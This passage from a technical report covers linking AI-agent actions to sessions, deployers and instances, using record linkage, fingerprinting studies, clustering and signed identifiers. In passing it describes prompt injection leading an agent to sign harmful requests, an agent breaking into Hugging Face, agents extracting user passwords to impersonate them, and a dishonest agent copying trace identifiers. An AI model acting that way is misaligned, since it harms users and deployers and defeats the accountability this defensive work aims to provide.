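This is likely with agents. Two unrelated people differ in their computers, habits and ways of writing, and these differences have largely separate causes. Two agents with different deployers may have the same model, which affects their wording, and the same framework, which affects their tools and the form of their network requests. If one company hosts both agents in its own data centre, they may also share a network region and machine type. Two deployers who choose the same product can therefore produce records that agree on several fields at once.

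For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) ran seven browsing agents 1,000 times each on a website they had built, and asked 56 students to do the same tasks. They recorded browser fingerprints, which combine details such as screen size, fonts and time zone. The students produced 57 different fingerprints, and the most common accounted for 12.5% of their visits. Manus, a cloud-based agent, produced only five, and one of them accounted for 96.6% of its visits. Two Manus visits picked at random would therefore have the same fingerprint at least 93% of the time, compared with at most 12.5% for two student visits. A *u* estimated from people would be far too low for comparing two Manus sessions.

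The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the students used their own computers while the researchers ran the agents themselves. Manus might also give other customers different machines. For agents that run locally, Wang and colleagues found that the number of fingerprints mostly reflected the number of test computers. Three of these agents (OpenAI's Atlas, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and the open-source Browser Use) had identical fingerprints when run on the same Mac.

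Agents from different companies can look alike at the network level too. For *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran six agent systems 30 times each on their own test website. The Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents had nearly identical encryption settings and request headers. A classifier that used either one alone never correctly identified Gemini.

A false link does more harm when the similar agents belong to different deployers. Eighteen copies of an agent run by one deployer may agree on every field, and an investigator may well pick the wrong copy, but the link still leads to the right deployer. When two unrelated deployers use the same product with its default settings, a false link could lead to the wrong one.

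Dependence also arises in files about people. Given names and family names are not independent, and Dasylva and colleagues report that assuming they are has biased estimates of the error rates. Statisticians can add terms for dependence to the model, but they have seldom made this work without a set of pairs already known to match or not. With too many unknowns, several answers may fit the data equally well. Binette and Steorts cite a comparison by Xu and colleagues in which allowing for dependence improved accuracy when the fields discriminated poorly and made little difference when they discriminated well. Dependence is therefore less of a concern for an investigator who has a long, distinctive text to search for than for one who has only times and network regions.

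### Estimating *m* and *u* without known matches

An investigator rarely has a supply of harmful actions already traced to the right sessions. Fellegi and Sunter suggested estimating the probabilities from how common each value is, together with prior knowledge of error rates, or from how often the fields agree. Since the late 1980s the usual method has been the expectation-maximisation algorithm, or EM, which Winkler and Jaro independently applied to the problem. In the version that Račinskij and colleagues describe, it works as follows:

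1. Guess *m* and *u* for every field, and the share of pairs that match.
2. Use these guesses to calculate the probability that each pair is a match.
3. Estimate each *m* again as the share of pairs that agree on the field, counting each pair in proportion to its probability of being a match. Do the same for *u* with the probability of a non-match. The new share of matches is the average probability over all pairs.
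4. Repeat from step 2 with the new values, typically until they stop changing.

The algorithm divides the pairs into two groups that differ in how often their fields agree. Calling one of the groups "matches" is an assumption. Sadinle notes that the algorithm will find two groups even if the files have no entity in common. For example, it might separate agents that use a popular framework from all the others.

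Sadinle tested the Fellegi-Sunter method with EM on artificial files of 500 people each, with deliberate errors in the names, ages and occupations. The method did very well when both files covered the same 500 people, but its precision fell as the overlap dropped to 50% and then 10%. At low overlap, the algorithm tended to put the pairs that disagreed on nearly everything in one group and all the rest in the other, so it counted many unrelated pairs as matches. Sending doubtful pairs to review hardly improved precision, because the thresholds used the same faulty estimates. Sadinle's method, which takes the one-to-one limit and the probable overlap into account, did much better, though its results also became less certain as errors increased and the overlap shrank.

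This could be a serious problem for linking agent records. Winkler's rule of thumb, from experience at the US Census Bureau, is that EM works well when more than 5% of the pairs are matches. The rule is not strict, since matches made up only 0.2% of the pairs in Sadinle's most favourable case. But they made up 0.02% in the least favourable, and they make up only 0.0001% in the invented example, so EM would have almost no information there about what a match looks like.

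Because nearly all the pairs are non-matches, *u* is easy to estimate. It is almost exactly the share of sessions that agree with the post on a field. A provider can also count the sessions that agree on several fields at once, which avoids assuming that the fields are independent. In the example, if the fields were independent, about seven sessions would agree on time, region and tool signature, including the true one. If the provider found 120, that would show that unrelated sessions agree far more often than the separate probabilities suggest.

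Dasylva and colleagues build a full method on counts of a record's neighbours, meaning the other records that resemble it. They treat each count as the true match, if there is one, plus a random number of false ones. The spread of these counts over many records lets them estimate *m*, *u* and the error rates without human review. But this requires many records, and one harmful post supplies only one count.

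Estimating the remaining quantity, *m*, with any confidence requires pairs of records known to match. A provider and a website could create such pairs by running test agents and keeping both sets of records. The accuracy of the estimate would depend on how closely the test agents resemble the agents that cause harm, whose deployers might be trying to avoid discovery.

### Linking by behaviour

Several studies from 2026 measured how well websites can recognise agents from their traffic and behaviour. Kang et al. and Wang et al. both trained classifiers on visits from known sources, then tested them on other visits. Kang et al. also included 30 people and three conventional web crawlers, although the crawlers left no on-page behaviour to record.

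| Study | Evidence | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues, six agent systems | Timing of requests | 86% | 86% |
| | Encryption settings | 81% | 77% |
| | Request headers | 81% | 82% |
| | Behaviour on the page | 100% | 100% |
| Wang and colleagues, seven agents and people | Browser fingerprint | 88% | 84% |
| | Behaviour on the page | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| | Both | 100% | 100% |

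Behaviour is so revealing because each system operates a page in its own way. Wang and colleagues found that some agents paste text into a form, while others type it with gaps of a few milliseconds between keys. Skyvern, an open-source agent, inserts most of a long text at once and types only the last 20 characters. Agents also scroll in jumps, while people scroll smoothly.

These results cover a handful of known systems on test websites. Kang and colleagues expect their classifier to get worse as agents change, and they did not test it on later versions. More importantly for attribution, both studies identify only the type of agent. If two agents have the same underlying system and make decisions in the same way, Kang and colleagues' classifier will treat them as one.

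Knowing the product is therefore about as useful as knowing the tool signature in the invented example. Agreement on the product adds less than two units of weight if three in ten sessions in a provider's log come from it, and nothing if they all do.

Knowing the model could be more useful, because it suggests which provider to ask. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models the same browsing software and had them answer questions on Wikipedia and shop on Amazon. They then trained a classifier to identify the model from its clicks, scrolls, key presses and pauses. The classifier's score, which combines precision and recall, ranged from 45% to 96% depending on the model, compared with about 7% for guessing. Pauses were the most informative feature. Adding random delays lowered the score, but retraining the classifier on delayed visits largely restored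 it.

The result depends heavily on the browsing software. When Lugoloobi and colleagues trained the classifier with one program and tested it with another, it did little better than chance. Training on both programs together brought the score back to between 74% and 81%. The classifier was also poor at detecting models that were not in its training data. With one such model, Seed-2.0-Lite, it did worse than chance on three of the four sets of tasks, although it identified that model more accurately than any other when the model was included in training. An investigator who does not know what software an agent used could easily send the request to the wrong company.

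### Linking by what an account writes

The experiments of Lermen and colleagues are closer to the attribution problem because they identify individuals. Besides the LinkedIn test, they split the comments of 5,000 Reddit users into earlier and later sets, separated by a year, and added 5,000 other users as distractor candidates. Their best method linked about a third of the users to their own later comments at 99% precision. It relied mainly on what people wrote about, such as their interests and circumstances, and much less on style.

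Recall was much higher when records shared more material. In a third test, users were matched only by the films they had discussed in different Reddit communities. At 90% precision, recall was 3% for users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% for those who had mentioned ten or more of the same films in both.

Agents may be harder to tell apart in this way. Much of an agent's style comes from its model, so agents that use the same model share much of their style. The content can be more distinctive if the deployer has given the agent unusual instructions or the agent has built up a long memory, but two agents with default instructions and similar tasks might write about much the same things. Lermen and colleagues filtered out bots when they assembled the 10,000 Reddit users, so their figures apply to people. The figures would be more relevant to something a deployer had written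 personally, like the statement about MJ Rathbun, if it was long enough and the deployer had written elsewhere about the same subjects.

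## Keeping one agent's records together over time

Linking a post to a session traces a single action. An investigator may also need to know whether the same agent sent last month's messages, or whether complaints from five websites concern five agents or one. Entity resolution groups all the records of one agent into a cluster and revises the clusters as new records arrive. Binette and Steorts describe it as a pipeline that converts the records to a common set of fields, selects which ones to compare, determines which belong together, and merges each group into one representative record.

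### Choosing which records to compare

A log of one million records contains about 500 billion pairs, which is too many to compare in detail. Blocking divides the log into blocks of records that share some key, and the software compares only records in the same block. Dividing the log into a thousand blocks of a thousand records leaves about 500 million pairs in total, a thousandth of the original number.

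If two records of the same agent fall into different blocks, the software never compares them and misses the link, however strong the other evidence is. Using more blocks makes linkage faster but splits more matches between blocks (Haque and Mengersen, 2020, *Assessing the accuracy of individual link with varying block sizes*). Binette and Steorts point out that the simplest kind of blocking amounts to assuming that the blocking key contains no errors.

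Blocking, which compares only records that share a chosen value, is risky for agents because that value can change from one record to the next. Blocking by account separates an agent's records when its deployer opens a new account, blocking by model separates them when the deployer switches models, and blocking by day separates them when the agent runs past midnight.

A common remedy is to use several keys and compare any two records that agree on at least one of them. *Large Scale Record Linkage in the Presence of Missing Data* (Ranbaduge, Christen and Schnell, 2021) cites a comparison in which methods that put each record into several blocks handled missing values best. An investigator could block once by account, once by network address and once by unusual phrases, and would then miss a match only if the records differed on all three.

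### How one false link spreads

If records A and B concern the same agent, and so do B and C, then A and C must as well. Software that compares records pair by pair can break this rule by linking A to B and B to C but not A to C. The simplest fix is transitive closure, which puts all records connected by any chain of links into one cluster.

Ranbaduge and colleagues give an example with two databases of people. The first lists a Peter Smith in London, with no street address, and a Peter with no surname at 43 Skye Place in Dublin. The second lists a Peter Smith at 43 Skye Place. All three records have the same date of birth, and the last one lacks the city that would tell the London and Dublin men apart, so the software would probably link it to both of the others. Transitive closure would then merge the two men into one person.

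The same thing can happen with a log entry that contains little more than a network address and the name of a popular framework. Suppose a log contains five records of one agent and five of another. Correct clustering gives 10 pairs for each agent, or 20 in total. If one false link joins the clusters, transitive closure produces a single cluster of ten records with 45 pairs. The 25 additional pairs are wrong because each links a record of one agent to a record of the other. In general, merging two agents' clusters of *a* and *b* records creates *a* × *b* wrong pairs, which is a million if each agent has a thousand records.

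A missed link usually does less damage. If the software has linked all ten pairs in a cluster of five records, losing one link changes nothing, because the two records are still connected through the other three. If only a chain of four links connects the records, losing an end link separates four correct pairs and losing a middle one separates six.

The table gives the effect on four measures. Pairwise precision and recall treat each pair of records in the same cluster as a link. Cluster precision is the share of the software's clusters that are exactly right, and cluster recall is the share of true clusters that it reproduces exactly.

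| Error | Pairwise precision | Pairwise recall | Cluster precision | Cluster recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One false link between the clusters | 44% (20 of 45) | 100% | 0% (0 of 1) | 0% (0 of 2) |
| One missed link, with other links intact | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One missed link in the middle of a chain | 100% | 70% (14 of 20) | 33% (1 of 3) | 50% (1 of 2) |

False mergers also become more likely as records accumulate. A false link in any one of 25 pairs would join the two clusters. If each pair independently had a 1% chance of a false link, the chance of a merger would be 22%. With a hundred records per agent, there are 10,000 such pairs, and even a false-link rate of one in 10,000 would give a 63% chance of a merger. A linking method that is good enough for one harmful post may therefore do badly on a year of records.

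*Entity Resolution in Practice* (2026) measured how much transitive closure can harm record matching. On a small, clean dataset of restaurants, the clusters were perfect. On two datasets where the software made more false links, closure chained unrelated records into enormous clusters through common values. A score that combines pairwise precision and recall fell from 0.540 to 0.000 on one dataset and from 0.667 to 0.002 on the other.

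### Methods that resist a bad link

When each record can match at most one record in the other file, Haque and Mengersen sort all pairs by weight and link the pair with the highest weight. They then delete every other pair that contains either record and continue down the list until the weights fall below a cut-off. In the example of the three Peters, this one-to-one constraint would have kept the second database's record from being linked to both men.

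The constraint is useful for single agent actions, because one model call normally produces one post. It does not apply to the agents themselves, because one agent may leave thousands of records in each log.

*Entity Resolution in Practice* describes another approach, which assigns each record to the cluster of its most similar neighbour, provided the similarity is above a threshold. This prevents false links from forming chains but leaves some matching records apart, so a later step compares whole clusters and joins those that belong together.

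Correlation clustering also uses the rejected pairs as evidence. It looks for the grouping that maximizes the number of links inside clusters plus the number of non-links between them. Suppose the software linked all 20 correct pairs in the example and made one false link. The method would keep the two agents apart, because that agrees with 44 of the software's 45 decisions (20 links inside and 24 non-links between), while merging them agrees with only 21. Finding the best grouping exactly is impractical for large files, so people use approximations, as Binette and Steorts note.

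*TransClean* (2025) uses similar reasoning to find false links without knowing the correct answers. It checks whether the pairs implied by transitive closure are consistent with the software's own decisions. In the example, one link implies 24 other pairs that the software had rejected, which makes that link suspicious. The check is weaker when two agents run the same framework with default settings, because the software might wrongly accept most of the 25 pairs, leaving few inconsistencies to expose the false link.

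Other methods model the clusters directly. They treat each record as a possibly distorted copy of a hidden entity's true details, and estimate which records share an entity and how many entities there are. They also give a probability for each grouping, so an investigator can see, for example, that two clusters have a 30% chance of being one agent. These methods need a lot of computation. Binette and Steorts report that one version was more than 200 times faster than its predecessor and could handle hundreds of thousands of records, which is still small for a model provider's log.

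These models suit people better than agents. They treat differences between records as distortions of fixed details, but an agent's account, model and tools may change. Many are also designed for clusters that stay small relative to the file, as in a census, where a person should appear once or twice, whereas a persistent agent can add records every minute.

### What merges and splits agents

Merging errors happen when unrelated agents share identifying details. Many customers of one hosting company may use the same network address, and the company may later reassign it, so links based on an address should expire. Different agents can also share a browser fingerprint. Wang and colleagues found that three agent products produced an identical fingerprint on the same Mac, and their classifier labelled it as Atlas every time because Atlas had produced it most often in training. Transitive closure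 on that fingerprint would have put all three products into one cluster.

Splitting errors come from changes in a single agent, some of which occur even when no one is trying to hide. In the same experiments, ChatGPT Agent sometimes reported a Linux computer and sometimes a Mac. Claude normally filled in a text field all at once, but entered the text key by key when instructed to type. Software that expected each agent to have one computer and one typing style would have split the records of both agents.

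Behaviour also varies by website, which is a serious problem for joining records across platforms. The classifier that Lugoloobi and colleagues built to recognise models scored between 71% and 81% on the websites it was trained on. It scored 30% when trained on Wikipedia and tested on Amazon, and 26% when trained on Amazon and tested on Wikipedia. Instructions also affect behaviour. When four models received a fixed browsing procedure, the score of a classifier trained on their earlier behaviour fell from 92% to 44%. These tests were about recognising models, and there is little reason to expect better results for individual agents.

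*New Model, Old Habits* (2026) studies agents that switch models between sessions but keep the record of earlier work. It proposes that the new model may pick up the old one's reasoning patterns and ways of using tools from that record. If so, an agent's behaviour might connect its sessions before and after a switch, at least while the old history remains in use. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* proposes a more direct method, a contract that specifies which parts of an agent may change and who may authorise its successor. An investigator could follow an agent's history this way only if the deployer kept it and handed it over.

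Merging different agents' records, like any false link, can put the blame on the wrong deployer. The harm from splitting one agent's records is easier to overlook. A persistent offender then looks like several agents with one complaint each, and none of them may seem worth investigating.

### Maintaining and correcting clusters

Clusters can change even when the records in them do not, as happened at PatentsView, a public database of US patents. Patents carry no unique identifier for inventors, so PatentsView's software groups inventor records that appear to name the same person, and it repeats this every quarter. *How to Evaluate Entity Resolution Systems* (Binette, Baek and colleagues, 2024) examined 18 releases from 2017 to 2023 and found that a software change around 2021 noticeably altered the clusters. Even among patent records from before August 2017, the average cluster size moved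 outside the range the paper estimated for the true clusters.

A cluster of agent records therefore needs a stable identifier and a dated list of its members. Otherwise, if a website blocked "agent 4417" in March, the number might refer to a different set of records by June. Simple statistics can help detect such changes. PatentsView's evaluators track the average cluster size, the share of records linked to at least one other, and how often different clusters share a name. For agents, a sudden rise in the number of accounts per cluster would be a reason to check for false mergers.

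Each link also needs its own record, listing the two entries it joins, the fields that agreed, the weight, the software version, the date and the name of any reviewer. In the example of two five-record clusters, a reviewer with this information could separate the two agents' records by deleting the one false link, rather than having to sort all ten records again.

Statistics Canada relies mainly on human review to measure the accuracy of its linkages. Clerks inspect a random sample of pairs, usually grouped by weight, and two or more clerks may check the same pair. For one census study, they reviewed whole groups of connected records, which makes it easier to see when only a weak link joins two groups. Review is slow and expensive, and Haque and Mengersen (2020), in *Improved assessment of the accuracy of record linkage*, warn that it may still not identify the correct link. When reviewers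 cannot decide whether two agents are the same, it is safest to record a possible link and exclude it from transitive closure.

After deleting a false link that merged two agents' records, whoever maintains the clusters should retire the old identifier, because earlier reports used it for both agents, and point it to the two new ones. They also have to tell everyone who relied on the old cluster, such as a website that blocked an account or a provider that suspended a customer, which requires a list of who received the cluster and when. Any error rates estimated from the false links need recalculating too. Published research offers little guidance on making these corrections. Binette and colleagues consider even the earlier steps, quality assurance and error analysis, mostly understudied.

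### Why small tests overstate accuracy

To measure accuracy, someone has to establish the correct clusters for at least a sample of records. PatentsView's evaluators pick a record at random, take the cluster the software gave it, remove any records that don't belong and search for any that are missing. This is more efficient than checking random pairs, because almost none of those match. In a database of about a million records, one corrected cluster of ten provides 45 matching pairs and rules out 10 million others.

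Calculating precision from the sampled records alone can greatly overestimate it. Binette, York and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Performance of Entity Resolution Algorithms*, tested this method on software whose true precision was 52%. The estimates were always above 80% and usually close to 100%.

This is because a small sample leaves out most of the lookalikes. As a log grows, the number of non-matching pairs that could be falsely linked increases roughly with the square of the number of records, while the number of matching pairs increases only in proportion to it. Suppose software falsely links one in a million non-matching pairs, and every agent has five records. A test file of 1,000 records contains 2,000 matching pairs and produces about 0.5 false links on average, so precision is almost 100%. A full log of a million records contains 2 million matching pairs but produces about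 500,000 false links. Even if the software finds every match, precision is then about 80%, before transitive closure spreads the errors.

The 2022 study corrects for this by also counting the links that leave each sampled cluster:

precision = correct links inside / (all links inside + half of the links leaving)

Links that leave a sampled cluster count as half because each one touches two clusters. With many sampled clusters, the calculation also weights each cluster by its chance of selection. Suppose an evaluator samples only the first agent from the merged cluster in the earlier example. Its five records have 10 correct links among themselves and 25 wrong links to the second agent's records. Ignoring the second agent gives a precision of 100%, whereas the corrected formula gives the true figure of 10 / (10 + 12.5), or 44%.

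For PatentsView, two staff members independently reviewed the same sample of 100 inventors. The researchers also used two older sets of labelled patents.

| Labelled records | Estimated pairwise precision | Estimated pairwise recall |
|---|---|---|
| 100 sampled inventors, first reviewer | 88% | 95% |
| 100 sampled inventors, second reviewer | 87% | 96% |
| Israeli inventors | 79% | 94% |
| 95 US inventors | 91% | 91% |

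The uncorrected calculation gave a precision of nearly 100% on all the labelled sets. The corrected estimates may still be slightly too high, because the reviewers started from the software's clusters and probably missed some errors.

Averages can also hide groups for which the software does worse. In the 2024 study, which used 400 labelled clusters, a score combining precision and recall differed by about five percentage points between inventors whose names suggested Asian or Pacific Islander ancestry and everyone else, though the estimate was uncertain. False mergers often came from shared names, and splits from variant spellings. An evaluation of agent clusters should report results separately for popular frameworks, because their users are the most likely to have their records merged with someone else's.

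### The missing test data for agents

Nobody can yet run such an evaluation for agents across platforms because, as of December 2026, no public dataset appears to combine agent records from several services and model providers and label them by instance or deployer.

The existing datasets are suited to narrower questions. Kang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues each used a single test website and labelled visits only by type of agent. Wang and colleagues also gave every trial its own web address, so they know exactly which records belong together. Lugoloobi and colleagues covered two websites but labelled visits by model, and they started each session in a fresh browser, which removes the continuity that entity resolution is supposed to detect. Chocron and colleagues released conversations and agent traces for testing their method of searching a provider's log. They did not release the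 raw conversation logs of their cybersecurity experiments because some contained personal information that they could not remove without distorting the data.

Privacy will be a greater obstacle with real customers. Volunteers could avoid much of this problem by running agents on cooperating websites for several months, with consent to share the providers' logs. The agents would have to change accounts and models during that time, and many deployers would have to use the same product with default settings, or the dataset would leave out the cases most likely to cause splits and false mergers. The dataset would also have to be large, or include a way to estimate links to agents outside it, to avoid the inflated precision that PatentsView's evaluators found.

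## Identifiers that agents carry and the records they leave

Investigators need record linkage and entity resolution when no identifier appears in every log. If an agent presented the same identifier to each service it used, and the services stored it, an investigator could look up the agent's actions instead of estimating which ones belong together. Chan and colleagues set out the basic design in 2024 and compared the identifier to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to find the maintenance and incident history of that particular aircraft.

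### An identifier and its attributes

Chan and colleagues describe an ID as a container for an identifier and a set of attributes. The identifier is a unique string that refers to one instance. In their simplest format, this string joins a code for the AI system to a code for the instance. The system code changes when the underlying model does, so part of MJ Rathbun's identifier would have changed every time the deployer switched models.

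An instance's ID can contain or link to attributes, which are any information about the instance. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with the system card (a document describing the AI system and its tests), a database of incidents involving the system, and the IDs of any instances that created this instance or were created by it. An ID could also include the agent's instructions or its user's name, though they think a user's identity should be included only when the stakes are high.

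Chan and colleagues describe a scenario in which a user tells an agent to run a phone scam, and the agent creates sub-agents, perhaps at several AI companies, to make the calls. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID with the record of the call. When victims complain, the police take the IDs to the AI companies, follow the links back to the original agent and find its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might find the user anyway by tracing network addresses, and then the IDs would only save time. The links are also easy to break. If a user copies the text of one session into a new one by hand, the AI company may not notice that the sessions are related.

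Existing identifiers do not show which AI agent instance took an action. An API key, the password that software uses to call a service, usually identifies a user or a device, and only to that service. Several agents can share an account. A request can include the name of an AI system, but any sender can use the same name.

Services, users and other agents that deal with an instance would receive its ID directly, and auditors or regulators could obtain it later from records. These parties need not all see the same attributes. An agent's instructions, for example, may contain private details about the user as well as signs that someone has hijacked the agent. An attribute stays hidden from some parties only as long as those who can see it do not share it.

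Even a randomly generated agent ID can reduce privacy. Services could compare the IDs they receive, much as advertisers use cookies to follow people between websites. The company that issued the IDs might also keep a table connecting them to customer accounts, which a thief could steal or a government could demand.

### Four conditions for trusting an ID

Suppose an airline's website receives an ID stating that its visitor is an agent hosted by a particular AI company. Chan and colleagues list four conditions that must hold before the airline can rely on the ID.

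| Condition | Attack that violates it | Suggested defence |
|---|---|---|
| The ID that arrives is the same as the one its author created | Tampering: someone alters the ID on the way | An encrypted connection, as on most websites |
| The stated author really created it | ID spoofing: someone forges an ID in the author's name | The author's digital signature |
| The ID belongs to the instance that presents it | Instance spoofing: someone uses a genuine ID for a different instance | A cryptographic connection between the ID and each output of the instance |
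| The airline trusts the author | None: this is a judgement about the author | Left open |

An ID can meet all four conditions and still be wrong, because a trustworthy author can make mistakes. Chan and colleagues point out that by April 2024 OpenAI had released new versions of the model but had not updated the GPT-4 system card.

Instance spoofing is the most dangerous of these attacks for attribution, because a genuine ID leads investigators to an innocent deployer. Chan and colleagues warn that relying heavily on insecure IDs could lead to false accusations against people who lack the expertise to find the flaw. They add that an ID should probably never be the only evidence.

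### What a digital signature proves

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. The signer's software computes the signature from the message and the private key, and anyone can check the result with the public key. If a single character of the message changes, the check fails. A valid signature therefore shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this message.

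Signing an ID prevents forgery, but it does not stop anyone from reusing a genuine ID. If an AI company signs the statement "instance 8812 runs on our system", the signature remains valid on every copy, so any website that receives the statement could give it to its own agent. The usual remedy is to put the instance's public key in the statement and have the instance sign every request with its private key. Each signed request includes the time and the recipient's name so that nobody can reuse it later or elsewhere. Someone who has copied only the statement does not have the private key and cannot sign new requests.

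Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object in *Binding Agent ID* that a private key proves only possession of the key. A thief who copied an agent's key could run a different program under the agent's name. The owner could also lend the key, although Chan and colleagues expect some reluctance, since a borrower might ruin the ID's reputation.

A signature also cannot show whose instructions the agent was following. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page. If the agent obeys, it signs the harmful request with its own key, and every check succeeds. The signature correctly identifies the instance, but an investigator who relies on it alone will blame the deployer for what may have been a stranger's instruction.

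### Following one flight booking

From a signed ID, the airline can tell which agent is making a request, but not what the user originally asked for or which agent in a longer chain misunderstood it. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), a September draft submitted to the IETF, proposes a way to record the whole chain.

In one example, a user asks an agent to book a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket they cannot cancel. To claim a refund, the user has to know which of the three agents was at fault.

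Kühlewind and Birkholz use the flight only to state the problem, and their sample records concern a calendar entry. With the same types of record and some invented prices, the flight might look like this:

| Who keeps the record | Type of record | What it contains | Event that led to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's software | Interaction | Request for one economy ticket, at most $300 | None |
| User's agent | Delegation | Agency's agent may buy one economy ticket, at most $300 | The user's request |
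| Agency's agent | Delegation | Airline's agent may issue one ticket in any class, at most $1,500 | The delegation to the agency |
| Airline | Action | Sale of one business-class ticket for $1,400 | The delegation to the airline |

Here the agency's agent was at fault because it dropped the user's limits. If the user's agent had left the limits out of its own delegation, it would have been at fault instead. If both delegations had included the limits, the airline would have sold something that nobody had authorised.

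An auditor can link the four records because each contains the same trace identifier, a string assigned to the original request and included in every later request. Each record also contains a reference to the event that led to it, so the auditor can put the records in order. No central organisation has to match the records, but every participant has to pass the identifier on.

In record linkage terms, a long random trace identifier has a *u* (the probability that unrelated records share it) of practically zero. Its *m* (the probability that related records share it) is the probability that everyone in the chain passed the identifier on and stored it. Two records with the same identifier are therefore almost certainly related, unless someone copied it on purpose. Until most companies pass on and store these identifiers, a missing one is very weak evidence that records are unrelated.

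#### Tokens

The trace identifier shows which records belong together, but not whether anyone had permission to act. To show permission, each agent presents a token, a piece of data that states what its holder may do. The sample token in the draft lists its issuer, the agent, the one service that should accept it, the time it expires, and the delegation chain from the user to the agent.

When an agent passes work to a sub-agent, the sub-agent should receive a token with reduced permissions. The delegation can be brief, lasting 29 minutes in one sample. The airline is supposed to check the token before it acts. If the token had kept the user's $300 limit, the airline could have refused the sale, and no investigation would have been needed.

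The draft has two versions of the delegation chain. The one in the token is cryptographically protected. The other is a plain list of names that participants copy into their records to make the records easier to follow. A dishonest agent could copy a trace identifier and a list of names from somebody else's booking, so an auditor has to compare the plain list with the chain in the token.

Another type of record captures changes to an agent's permissions during a task. Suppose the user's agent finds no economy seats and asks whether it may book business class. If the user approves, the record shows the old and new permissions, the time and the user's approval. The expensive ticket would then be recorded as the user's choice. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, warns that agents that ask too often train people to click "allow" without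 thinking. An approval record proves that the user clicked, but it is weaker evidence that they understood what they were approving.

#### An independent store and a public log

Once the user complains, the agency has a reason to change "$1,500" to "$300" in its record. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore want an auditing service that is independent of the agents to collect the records, sign them and register them with a transparency log. The log can store a hash of the record, a short string that changes if any part of the record does. The log's keeper adds the hash to a list from which nobody can remove entries and issues a receipt. If the agency later produces an altered record, the hash of that record will not match the receipt.

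A receipt proves only that the record existed in that form when it reached the log. If the agency's agent had written "$300" in its record from the start, while asking the airline for a ticket at up to $1,500, the false record would still have a valid receipt. The airline's record would expose the false entry, because it describes the request as the airline received it.

Kühlewind and Birkholz also allow for attestation, in which a record comes with evidence of what software was running and how it was configured when the record was made. The weakest form is the agent's own signature. In a stronger form, an outside service checks evidence about the machine and vouches for it. Attestation could show that the agency was running its approved software, but that software might still drop a price limit.

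They also describe a simpler arrangement without an outside store, in which each agent keeps its own records and sends copies to the agents it deals with. The airline would then have a copy of the agency's record from the day of the booking, so the agency could not alter its own version without creating a discrepancy. This protects the user less if the agency and the airline cooperate.

These records expose a lot about the user. Prompts can contain personal or confidential information, and even a log of hashes shows when an interaction took place. A trace identifier that lets an auditor follow a booking also lets the companies involved follow it. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting the identifiers so that only chosen auditors can read them, or using a different one for each service where nobody needs to connect the records. They also suggest replacing the list of earlier participants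 with an opaque code when a request leaves an organisation. An investigator would then need that organisation's help to decode it, which restores some of the dependence on cooperation that the shared identifier was meant to remove.

### Where the trail breaks

The damage from a missing record depends on whether the participant still passes on the trace identifier. If the booking agency keeps no records but passes the identifier on, the airline's record refers to an earlier event that nobody has a record of, so the auditor knows that the gap lies between the user's agent and the airline. If the agency also drops the identifier, the airline's record looks like the start of a new request, and only the time, route and passenger name connect it to the user's request. Kühlewind and Birkholz say that their design does not handle a service that refuses to record what happened, or participants who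 all collude.

When a company's agents share an API key or a client identifier, neither one shows which agent acted. The airline's log can identify the agency, which may be enough for the user to get a refund, but not the agent at fault.

The key may not even identify the right company. NIST points out that anyone who obtains an API key can use it, and that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. A bearer token also works for whoever presents it. If someone stole the agency's key or token, the airline's records would attribute the thief's actions to the agency. Tokens that work only with the agent's private key, as in the OAuth extension DPoP, remove much of this risk.

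An ordinary browser login leaves no sign of delegation. If a user gives an agent their password and the agent makes a purchase on an airline's website, the airline records a purchase by the user. The record has no token or trace identifier, and possibly nothing else to suggest that an agent was involved. NIST says that giving agents personal and company passwords has quickly become common, and that businesses may struggle to tell such an agent from its user. The same problem arises when an agent runs on a person's computer under that person's user account.

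The airline's record leads to a legal person in this case, who is probably the right principal. But the user has no way to show that the agent bought the ticket against instructions, and someone who bought the ticket personally could falsely blame an agent. Software that recognises agents by their typing and scrolling might show that an agent was present, but not what the user had told it to do.

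Agents can also acquire passwords partway through a task. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect AI models to tools, has a feature for asking the user for more information. Its specification warns against using it for sensitive information, but NIST notes that an agent could use it to obtain a password and then impersonate the user. NIST concludes that people will keep sharing passwords until the secure method is also easy. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, is working on agent login credentials that remain connected to a user's identity, but this work is at an early stage.

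### What an identifier is bound to

Several groups are working on agent identifiers, but these refer to different things. A website that verifies one may learn which company, program, running copy of a program or user account it belongs to. Anyone who confuses these can easily blame the wrong party.

#### Signed web requests

Under Web Bot Auth, an automated visitor signs its requests to a website, and the website checks the signature against a published key to establish which key holder sent the request. If an AI company hosts the agent, the key is probably the company's, so the website learns whom to ask but not which customer was responsible. Knowing whom to ask would have been useful in the Hugging Face attack described earlier, since Hugging Face did not know to contact OpenAI, but an agent that is breaking into a system has no need to sign its requests.

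#### Workload identity and OAuth

Workload identity treats an agent as a running piece of software. The organisation in charge of a group of systems issues the identifier, together with a short-lived credential that works only with a key the software generates and keeps. SPIFFE is one framework for this, and the IETF's WIMSE group is extending the approach to software that works across several systems. Workload identity comes closest to identifying a running copy, provided the organisation gives each copy its own identifier. It does not by itself show who the agent is working for.

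OAuth can connect an agent to the user it acts for, because its Token Exchange extension lets a token name both. This ties the agent's authority to an account. Whether that account can be traced to a legal person depends on what its owner had to prove when opening it. Kühlewind and Birkholz use workload identity to identify the agent and OAuth to give it authority.

#### Binding Agent ID

Lin and colleagues propose BAID, a system that builds an agent's identifier from a hash of its program, a hash of its configuration, the user's identifier and a readable name. The user registers the agent's identifier on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls. Before registering, users prove that they are real people, without publishing their names.

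When another party wants to check the agent, the agent produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The check has several parts:

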